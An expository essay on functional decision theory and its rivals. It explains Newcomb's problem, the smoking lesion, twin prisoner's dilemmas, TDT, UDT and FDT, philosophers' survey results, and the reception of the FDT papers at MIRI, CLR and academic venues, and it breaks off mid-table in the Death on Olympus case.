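# Functional decision theory: its reception in academic philosophy and at the Center on Long-Term Risk

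## Newcomb's problem, the two standard theories and the two institutes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as an alternative to the two theories that philosophers had argued over since the 1970s, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Both men worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Academic philosophers later took up the theory, some to develop it and others to criticise it. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an institute also outside the universities, has worked on related questions about cooperation and threats between agents who may reason alike.

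CDT and EDT lead to the same act in most ordinary choices. An agent following either theory takes the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. This difference matters only in Newcomb-like problems, where your act is evidence about something valuable that it does not cause.

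### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right about 99% of such choices has already predicted hers. If the predictor expected her to one-box, the opaque box contains $1,000,000; otherwise it is empty. Nothing she does now will change the contents.

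EDT is the view that you should choose the act on which, once you learn you have done it, you expect the best outcome. In symbols:

EDT(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · V(a, s)

Here *a* is an act, *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, V(a, s) is the value of doing *a* in state *s*, and P(s | a) is the probability of *s* given that the agent does *a*. If she takes one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. With these sums of money, and a predictor equally accurate about both kinds of chooser, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

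CDT is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The formula differs in one place:

CDT(a) = Σₛ P(a □→ s) · V(a, s)

The new term, P(a □→ s), is the probability that *s* would hold if the agent were to do *a*. Kocurek uses this version for simplicity in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Yudkowsky and Soares use the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the node for her act directly, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The prediction is not downstream of the act, so it does not change.

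Let *p* be her probability that the opaque box is full. Since her choice does not affect the contents, *p* is the same in both calculations. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

The two probabilities can differ even when no predictor is involved. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a rational agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learned that she took the $1, you would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that someone nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But had she taken the $1 in the situation as it actually is, she would have been $99 worse off. EDT uses the first kind of reasoning to evaluate acts, and CDT uses the second.

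A predictor can foresee which theory an agent follows, so people who follow EDT usually leave with a million dollars and people who follow CDT usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers have long pressed this point against two-boxers under the name "Why ain'cha rich?" The standard reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the causal decision theorist James Joyce, is that the predictor rewards irrationality. When the two-boxer arrives, there is no million for her to take, so she would gain nothing by leaving the thousand behind. A predictor could also enrich everyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that would not make the rule rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor, unlike this one, pays people for their choice and not for how they reach it, so an agent who predictably takes one box gets the million whatever her reasoning. The fact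 that one-boxers end up richer does not settle the matter by itself, because the two sides disagree about whether a choice should be judged by it.

### The smoking lesion and the twin

The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms, is the usual reason for hesitating to accept EDT, despite its appeal in Newcomb's problem to anyone who wants the million. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

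On the causal calculation, she smokes, because smoking doesn't change her chance of cancer and adds $1,000 of pleasure. For the evidential calculation, suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers have the lesion. Then 79.4% of smokers and 20.6% of abstainers get cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 + 0.206 × $1,000,000 = $207,000, and abstaining is worth 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000. An agent who plugs these figures into the EDT formula abstains. She would abstain even if the correlation were very weak, because at these stakes a difference of more than 0.1 percentage points in the cancer rate outweighs the pleasure of smoking.

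This is a problem for EDT because abstaining doesn't affect whether she has the lesion. She gives up $1,000 and gets only an encouraging sign. Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, and that an agent can usually notice what she wants. Once she has taken her craving into account, smoking may give her no further evidence about the lesion, and the evidential case against it disappears. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", after the felt urge, and associate it with Ellery Eells. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of EDT that recommends smoking for this reason also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist who favours one-boxing therefore needs to explain why self-knowledge should screen off the evidence in the smoking case but not in Newcomb's problem.

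Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper is one of the founding statements of CDT, argued that no consistent agent can both one-box and smoke. Their reason was that in each problem a background process the agent cannot influence fixes whether she gets the million, and her act fixes only whether she gets an extra thousand. If the cases are alike, she must either two-box and smoke or one-box and abstain. FDT's supporters deny that they are alike, and under FDT the agent one-boxes and smokes.

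The twin prisoner's dilemma is a difficulty for CDT. An agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms and unable to communicate, must each cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other reasons in the same way from the same considerations. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor and the same table of payoffs for the agent.

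| The agent's choice | Twin cooperates / box is full | Twin defects / box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect / take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The lower row is better by $1,000 in each column, and the agent's choice doesn't affect which column she is in, so a causal decision theorist defects. Her twin does the same, and they get $1,000 each. Two evidential decision theorists would cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, because each regards her own cooperation as nearly conclusive evidence of the other's. An agent who follows FDT also cooperates. Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation between similar reasoners in such a dilemma "superrationality".

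This case is harder for a causal decision theorist to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, because no eccentric benefactor is rewarding foolishness. Two people who follow CDT do badly simply because they are paired with each other. A causal decision theorist can still reply that each twin would have done even worse by cooperating alone, and that an unlucky choice of partner is not a flaw in reasoning. Whether that reply is convincing depends on whether one thinks the relevant comparison holds the other twin's choice fixed, and neither side can prove its answer from premises the other accepts.

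### How philosophers divide

In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers asked the faculty of 99 leading philosophy departments thirty questions, including one about Newcomb's problem. Their paper *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014) reported that 31.4% of 931 respondents accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 21.3% one box. The remaining 47.4% gave some other answer, including that they were undecided or did not know the problem well enough.

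The pair repeated the survey in 2020 with a much wider population. PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, the official tabulation, gives 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one. These figures are higher than the 2009 ones because they leave out 714 of the 1,785 respondents, who skipped the question or were insufficiently familiar with it. Counted in the 2009 way and over comparable departments, the shares were 31.2% for two boxes and 20.1% for one, so opinion had barely changed since 2009.

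Specialists lean much further toward taking two boxes. The table shows the results for both years. Its figures for decision theorists come from two posts on Less Wrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009: *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* for the first survey and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* for the second.

| Group | Respondents | Two boxes | One box |
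|---|---|---|---|
| All faculty, 2009 | 931 | 31.4% | 21.3% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 61.3% | 25.8% |
| All respondents with an answer, 2020 | 1,071 | 39.0% | 31.2% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 73% | 21% |

The two surveys included only 31 and 48 specialists, so the apparent rise from 61% to 73% could easily be noise, especially since the second survey drew on more departments. The gap between specialists and everyone else is large in both years and is the more secure finding. One possible explanation is that studying the arguments persuades people to take both boxes. Another is that people who already find causal reasoning natural are more likely to become decision theorists.

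Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, then researchers at CLR's predecessor, collected the available polls in *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* and found that groups outside philosophy divided more evenly than philosophers, with a tendency toward one box. Less Wrong readers were an extreme case, with 61.4% choosing one box and 6.6% choosing two in the forum's 2012 survey. The post reporting those numbers mentions a possible cause: nearly everything on the forum about decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it.

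So most of the people who first developed FDT disagreed with most of the people who would referee it about the best-known case in the field. But the survey does not measure support for the theories themselves. A respondent who takes one box might follow EDT, FDT or something else, and a respondent who takes two might accept EDT together with the tickle defence.

### MIRI and CLR

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. For most of its history, its main work was technical research on how to make smarter-than-human machines safe. Decision theory was relevant to this research because a computer program can be in situations that sound fanciful for a human. It can have exact copies, and another party can predict what it will do by reading or running its code. It may even know its own code, and Kocurek identifies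 agents of that kind as the original motivation for FDT.

MIRI's researchers also wanted a theory that an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself, and CDT does not meet this requirement. An agent who follows CDT would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the predictor made a forecast, because this would cause the million to be there. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the agent would modify itself to stop using CDT in future Newcomb-like problems but continue using it in any that had already begun. Some causal decision theorists accept this result and see nothing irrational in it. But it is a practical worry for someone designing a machine, because the machine may not keep the decision procedure it was given.

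CLR began in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) and changed its name in 2020. It aims to reduce the risk of futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale, and much of its research concerns conflict between powerful AI systems. It has a reason to study decision theory because what such systems would do when they bargain with or threaten one another depends partly on how they make decisions. FRI's researchers were also interested in the idea that if your choice is evidence about the choices of people like you, it may also be evidence about agents much too far away for you ever to affect. This idea led to work on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal to benefit the values of distant, similar agents because doing so is evidence that they benefit yours. CLR's *Overview* lists ECL work from 2017 to 2025, although CLR notes that ECL is no longer among its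 research priorities.

### What counts as uptake

An academic field can take up an outside idea in several ways, which are easily confused. A journal or conference may publish the work after review. Other scholars may cite it, sometimes only in a list of alternatives. They may use it, by applying it to a new problem or repairing part of it. They may criticise it, which takes more attention than citing it. Or they may endorse it, meaning that they believe it is correct.

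Kocurek's paper, published in the proceedings of the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium, cites FDT and tries to solve one of its main technical problems, its reliance on counterpossibles, which are conditionals about what would be so if something impossible were true. Yet Kocurek supports CDT, disagrees with FDT's advocates about the cases that motivate the theory, and grants their verdicts only for the sake of discussion. Counting the paper's citation of FDT as support for the theory would therefore misrepresent Kocurek's view.

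Resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than any of these. Yudkowsky and Soares name earlier writers who explored similar ideas, including the philosophers David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn. A philosopher who defends one-boxing may have got the idea from that older literature rather than from MIRI. Showing influence requires a citation, an acknowledgement or some other trace of contact.

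## Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Functional decision theory is the last of three closely related theories. Yudkowsky devised the first, timeless decision theory (TDT), and mentioned it on Less Wrong well before he explained it. Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish it soon and in August 2009 wrote up an alternative, later called updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky responded within a week with a summary of TDT, and a long paper followed in 2010.

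### Choosing the result of a computation

In his summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both multiply 123 by 456. Suppose you know the exact physical state of each machine but have not worked out the product. By the usual rules for causal graphs, if you know everything upstream of two events and neither influences the other, seeing one should give you no information about the other. Yet if you learn that the display on Mars reads 56,088, you know what the display on Venus reads. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs an extra node for the product itself, with arrows running to both displays. You can be uncertain about that node even when you know all the physical facts, because you haven't done the arithmetic.

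He treats decisions in the same way. An agent's deliberation is a computation that takes in her beliefs and goals and returns an act. The same computation may also run elsewhere, for example in a twin's head or in a predictor's simulation of her. An agent who follows TDT chooses as if she were settling the result of the computation, and with it whatever happens in every place where it runs. She picks the act *a* that maximises

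Σₒ P(this computation returns a □→ o | r) · U(o)

Here *o* ranges over outcomes, U(o) is the value of each, and *r* is the rest of the universe as she knows it. As in the formula for CDT, □→ means "if it were so, then". A timeless decision theorist supposes a change in the result of the computation behind her act, rather than in the physical act itself, as a causal decision theorist does.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) applies this to Newcomb's problem with an agent named Andy. The predictor has simulated Andy, so the computation Andy uses to choose has already run once in the simulation. If it returns "one box", the simulated Andy took one box too and the million is there, so Andy takes one box. He does the same if the predictor used some other method, as long as he thinks the prediction very probably matches his choice.

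The paper replaces the smoking lesion with a story about chewing gum. People with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses, although gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers die more often overall because most of them have the gene, so a naive evidential decision theorist abstains. A timeless decision theorist chews because the result of her computation does not affect her genes. Yudkowsky also argues that if she supposes her reasoning ends in abstinence, she must suppose that everyone who reasons as she does abstains too, so abstaining would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene.

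This gave Yudkowsky an answer to Gibbard and Harper, who held that the two kinds of problem have the same structure. A causal decision theorist would bind himself in advance to taking one box, but he would not bind himself to avoiding gum, because doing so would not affect whether he has the gene. So the cases differ even by the standards of CDT. But two-boxers deny that one-boxing is right after the predictor has filled the boxes, and the argument does not establish that it is.

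TDT was unfinished. Yudkowsky put off the formal algorithm because he wanted to add steps related to "ratifiability", Richard Jeffrey's requirement that a choice should still look best once you know you have made it. The theory also covered only problems in which other agents respond directly to what you choose.

A commenter on the 2009 summary showed why the second limit matters. You submit a program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against programs that follow TDT. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The TDT programs have access to your program's code, but in any one match a TDT program's opponent is equally likely to be your program or another TDT program. Suppose your program follows CDT and always defects. A TDT program then expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting,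 so it cooperates and your program gets 6. If you had submitted a TDT program, it would have cooperated too and gotten 5. Yudkowsky replied that the example fell outside his class of problems, because the opponents were responding to how your program's choice depended on theirs. He regarded the general case as open.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) poses a problem that UDT handles and TDT does not. A predictor you know is honest and reliable tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts you would have paid on tails. You first hear of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet her again.

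A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation she might face. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs the agent $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* observes that followers of CDT and EDT refuse at that point, although they would have agreed to the arrangement beforehand.

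A follower of TDT refuses too. She supposes that if her computation had produced a different result, the prediction would have been different. But the prediction matters only if the coin lands heads, and she knows that it landed tails. This knowledge is part of *r* in her formula, so the coin lands tails in every scenario she compares, and paying leaves her $100 poorer. In Newcomb's problem she has not seen inside the opaque box, so the prediction still makes a difference to her. Not everyone reads TDT this way, and LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes its answer as seemingly undefined. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2009 summary that TDT left some problems open and that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them.

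### Choosing a policy by the prior

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the agent as a computer program, S. The program receives a string of data, X, that contains all its memories and perceptions, and it must return an output. Dai represents the world as a larger program that calls S at various points. For each possible output, S estimates how the world would run if S returned that output on receiving X, then returns the output with the highest expected value. S never discards the possible worlds that X seems to rule out and recalculates the probabilities of the rest.

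In counterfactual mugging, the world-program has two branches, each with a probability of 0.5. In the tails branch, S receives the input "tails" and pays or refuses. In the heads branch, the predictor works out what S would return on "tails" and gives S $10,000 if the answer is "pay". S's output on "tails" therefore affects both branches. S does not update on seeing "tails", so the heads branch keeps its original weight. Paying then has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing, and S pays. Dai's post did not yet use the word "updateless", as the online *Timeline of decision theory* notes, but the theory's name refers to this lack of updating.

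An updateless agent still responds to evidence, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each ball comes out, the agent must state the probability that it will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. After one red ball has come out, the best answer is 4/9, because four of the remaining nine balls are red. Ordinary updating gives the same number. The agent's behaviour therefore varies with what she has seen, but her prior, the probabilities she held before making any observation, stays fixed. She uses it to judge which way of responding to observations is best.

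Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, and he repaired this in 2010. To see the difficulty, suppose that two copies of an agent wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2 and win a prize only if they press different buttons. If each copy considers only its own room, neither button looks better than the other, and they may both press the same one. They need a joint plan, such as "left in room 1, right in room 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for the repaired version, in which the agent first scores every complete policy *f*:

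EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

Here *E* is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows *f*, and U(E) is its value. She finds the policy with the highest score and then does what it prescribes for the input she received.

Whether an updateless agent should pay in the mugging depends on her prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. Let *p* be the probability of meeting the second being and not the first. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. One reply was that the first being is standing in front of you and the second is not, but an updateless agent can't use this to change her probabilities. She needs a prior that made beings of the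 second kind less likely from the start, and it is not obvious where such a prior should come from.

### FDT and subjunctive dependence

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) identified policy selection and logical counterfactuals as promising recent ideas. Logical counterfactuals are suppositions about what would follow if a computation had a different result. Two years later, they became the central idea of FDT, a theory modelled closely on CDT.

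Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, and they illustrate this with another pair of calculators. The two are on opposite sides of the globe and may differ in design, but both work properly and both are adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, so will the other. The displays agree because both machines compute the same function, not because one display causes the other. The relation can also be weaker. If a cosmic ray might have disturbed one of the calculators, you could still infer a good deal about its display from the other's. A predictor who is right 99% of the time stands in this weaker relation to the agent.

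Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down what a calculator in Paris displays, she would have written something else had it displayed something else. Coincidence does not create subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the scribe bought a green one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that subjunctive dependence does not require a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, but humans and a distant alien species could discover arithmetic independently, and their calculators would still agree.

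The formula for FDT is easiest to read beside the one for CDT. Both write *do* for the operation of setting a node in one of Pearl's graphs:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

*P* gives the agent's probabilities, *G* is her graph of what depends on what, *x* is her observation, E[V] is expected value, and "argmaxₐ" means "the act *a* that makes this largest". F(x), a simplification of the paper's notation, is the node in her graph for the output of her own decision function when it receives *x*. The formulas differ in two ways. A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of the function that produces it. A CDT agent also considers only worlds that fit her observation, while an FDT agent uses the observation only to choose the node to intervene on. Because of this second difference, FDT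 agrees with UDT in counterfactual mugging.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy. They wrote the paper in terms of acts because this was simpler to explain and, as far as they could tell, the difference mattered only in certain problems with several agents.

### The procedure in the twin dilemma

The paper's opening example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an FDT agent reasons as follows.

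1. She draws a graph with a node for the output of her decision function. Arrows run from it to her own act and to her twin's, because both of them are computing that function.
2. She sets the node to "cooperate" and follows the arrows. Both cooperate, and she gets $1,000,000.
3. She sets the node to "defect" and follows the arrows. Both defect, and she gets $1,000.
4. She compares the two sums and cooperates.

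An FDT agent leaves out the payoffs for choosing differently from her twin, $1,001,000 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator, because one function would have to return two different outputs on the same input. A CDT agent holds her twin's act fixed while varying her own, so she does consider these payoffs, and they make defection look better to her.

An FDT agent may cooperate even if the other player might not be an exact twin. Let *r* be the probability that the other player is computing the same function, and suppose that otherwise he cooperates with some fixed probability *c*. Cooperating has an expected value of [r + (1 − r)c] × $1,000,000, and defecting has an expected value of (1 − r)c × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is r × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so an FDT agent cooperates whenever *r* is above 0.1%.

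### Verdicts on five problems

The three theories give these answers in their standard forms:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
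| Death in Damascus | No stable answer | Stay | Stay |

In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent draws arrows from her decision function to her act and to the prediction. Setting the function's output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 99% likely to be empty. The expected values are therefore the same as EDT's, although she reaches them by intervening on the node for her decision function rather than by treating her act as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the worry that, because she knows she is a one-boxer and is therefore confident that the million is there, she will decide to take the other box as well. They answer that to imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her function returning "two boxes", which the predictor would have foreseen.

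In the smoking lesion, an arrow runs from the agent's function to her act, but none runs to the cancer, because the cancer doesn't depend on a prediction of what she will do. Her chance of cancer is therefore the same whichever act her function outputs, so she smokes.

The smoking lesion is an awkward example because the lesion works by changing what the agent wants. An agent who doesn't know whether she has it therefore doesn't know her own desires, or even which of two decision functions she is running. Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that a population of EDT agents would all abstain, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. They recommend that philosophers drop the example.

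They prefer a case from Soares and Fallenstein called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains that it sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. An EDT agent pays, since paying would show that the house has no termites. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because she would pay even with perfect knowledge of her own desires.

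An FDT agent refuses. Her output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. If *t* is the prior probability of termites, a policy of refusing costs *t* × $1,000,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs (1 − *t*) × $1,000 more. CDT agents also refuse, so the case is evidence against EDT but doesn't favour FDT over CDT.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a case in which both CDT and EDT do badly. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is safe, a follower of CDT sees nothing to gain by paying, and a follower of EDT would consider it bad news to learn that she had paid. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to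 pay, and the driver leaves them there.

An FDT agent pays once she is in the city, because the driver's decision depended on what her decision function returns in that situation. If dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and the driver is 99% accurate about both honest and dishonest promises, an agent who pays loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An agent who refuses loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.

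Yudkowsky had already listed the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves, although a TDT agent refuses to pay the counterfactual mugger. The two cases differ probably because the coin lands the same way whatever the agent decides, while her presence in the city depends on the driver's prediction of what she will do. When she supposes that her computation had returned "refuse", she must also suppose that she never reached the city.

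In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second only if she expected the agent to leave the first box behind on seeing both full. The agent sees that both are full. Followers of CDT and EDT take both, and because the predictor can foresee this, they almost always find the second box empty.

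An FDT agent uses separate nodes for what her function returns when she sees a full box and when she sees an empty one. Since she sees a full box, she intervenes on the first node, which the prediction depends on. Suppose she would take both boxes if she saw an empty one. Then setting the "full" node to "one box" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and setting it to "two boxes" is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only the full box, even though she can see the other $1,000 and could take it without losing the million.

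Many people think you should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is inconsistent, because in each case someone gives you $1,000,000 if she expects you to give up $1,000 afterwards. They attribute the difference in intuitions to framing, or to the moral associations of repaying a rescuer. They also point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent case to avoid learning what the second box contains, and that it is strange for a rational agent to pay to avoid free information. A critic can answer that the matching structures show only that the two cases should be treated alike. Someone who is sure about the boxes could give up the intuition about the driver, or could keep paying the driver for moral reasons unrelated to prediction.

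Death in Damascus comes from a story that Gibbard and Harper used. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there because Death's appointment book already listed Aleppo. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. An FDT agent treats her decision function as determining both the entry in Death's book and her own movements. Death will be in whichever city she chooses, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

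A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If she expects to stay, she expects Death in Damascus and wants to leave; if she expects to leave, she expects Death in Aleppo and wants to stay. Joyce's remedy is for her to settle on probabilities at which the two options look equally good. If *q* is the probability that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth q × $1,000,000 − $1,000. These are equal when *q* is 50.05%, so she stays with that probability and otherwise wastes $1,000 on a camel to Aleppo.

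Yudkowsky and Soares think that her reasoning has a worse consequence. If someone offered to sell her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict, she would refuse. Using the coin would give her a real 50% chance of living, but she calculates that she already has a chance at least that good.

### What the formula leaves out

Each of these verdicts depends on which arrows the agent draws. FDT's formula takes the graph *G* as given, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they do not know how to construct it. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for arrows that lead from a function's output to the rest of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they say the theory's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.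 Counterpossibles are difficult because a function that returns "one box" on a certain input does so by logical necessity, so supposing that it returned "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 had a different sum.

They tried to avoid the impossible supposition that the agent's actual decision function gives a different output. The agent might instead ask what would happen if she used a different function, which is at least possible. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled her actual function. To get the right answer, she must imagine that the predictor's forecast changes as if her actual function had behaved differently, which requires the same impossible supposition.

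Yudkowsky and Soares describe the gap as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false, and ordinary people can think about how others would have predicted them had they been different. This is a fair reason to expect that some account exists, but until someone supplies one, Yudkowsky and Soares are placing the arrows in each example by their own judgment. That judgment is easy to accept when the example involves two calculators or an exact twin, but harder to accept when it involves a driver who reads faces.

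### An umbrella term

FDT's looseness was partly deliberate, according to the MIRI researcher Abram Demski. He was replying to the philosopher William MacAskill, who complained in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that Yudkowsky and Soares never made clear what they meant by saying that FDT gets the most utility. Demski wrote that he understood FDT as an "umbrella term" for MIRI-style decision theories, meant to convey the main points "without making too many commitments".

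These theories have much in common. Their supporters hold that an agent chooses the output of a computation that may run in several places, rather than a single bodily movement. They compare outputs by supposing that the computation had returned something else wherever it runs, so each theory needs some way of reasoning about logical impossibilities or logical uncertainty. They keep the rule of maximising expected utility. They also want an agent who doesn't need to bind herself in advance, because she will later do what she would have bound herself to do. TDT falls short of this last aim in counterfactual mugging, where an agent who follows it would gladly have committed to paying before the coin toss but refuses to pay after it.

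For a precise standard of success, Demski pointed to UDT, on which the best policy is the one with the highest expected value under the agent's own prior. MacAskill had objected to this standard. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Judging by the prior seems to favor ordering avocado. Demski replied that the prior ranks policies, and that "order whichever you turn out to like" has a higher expected value than "order avocado whatever happens", even under the old probabilities. He conceded that the standard covers only single-player problems, and not games between several agents or uncertainty about logical facts, which is where the FDT paper had concentrated.

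## How the papers fared at conferences and journals

Two papers introduced FDT to academic philosophers. Soares wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, and a philosophy journal rejected it after at least one round of revision. He wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher specialising in decision theory. The *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective journals in the field, published it in 2020. Both papers defend FDT and leave the same problem about counterpossibles unsolved, so comparing them gives some idea of what referees would accept.

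### The workshop paper

MIRI announced the paper with Levinstein in a March 2017 blog post, *New paper*. The paper was presented that May in Seattle at the Formal Epistemology Workshop, a conference on the theory of knowledge, decision theory and related subjects.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), Soares and Levinstein tried to get around the stalemate over Newcomb's problem. They conceded that intuitions about the problem were too divided to be convincing evidence either way, and looked for cases with less controversial answers. They used XOR blackmail against EDT. Their cases against CDT were Death in Damascus and one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which a CDT agent declines to buy an unpredictable coin. They admitted that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, so they added a new case, Death on Olympus, meant to count against every standard version.

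In this story Death predicts where the agent will be and goes there. Escaping him is worth $1,000 to her. She can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her and leaves her $500 ahead.

| The agent's choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
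| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

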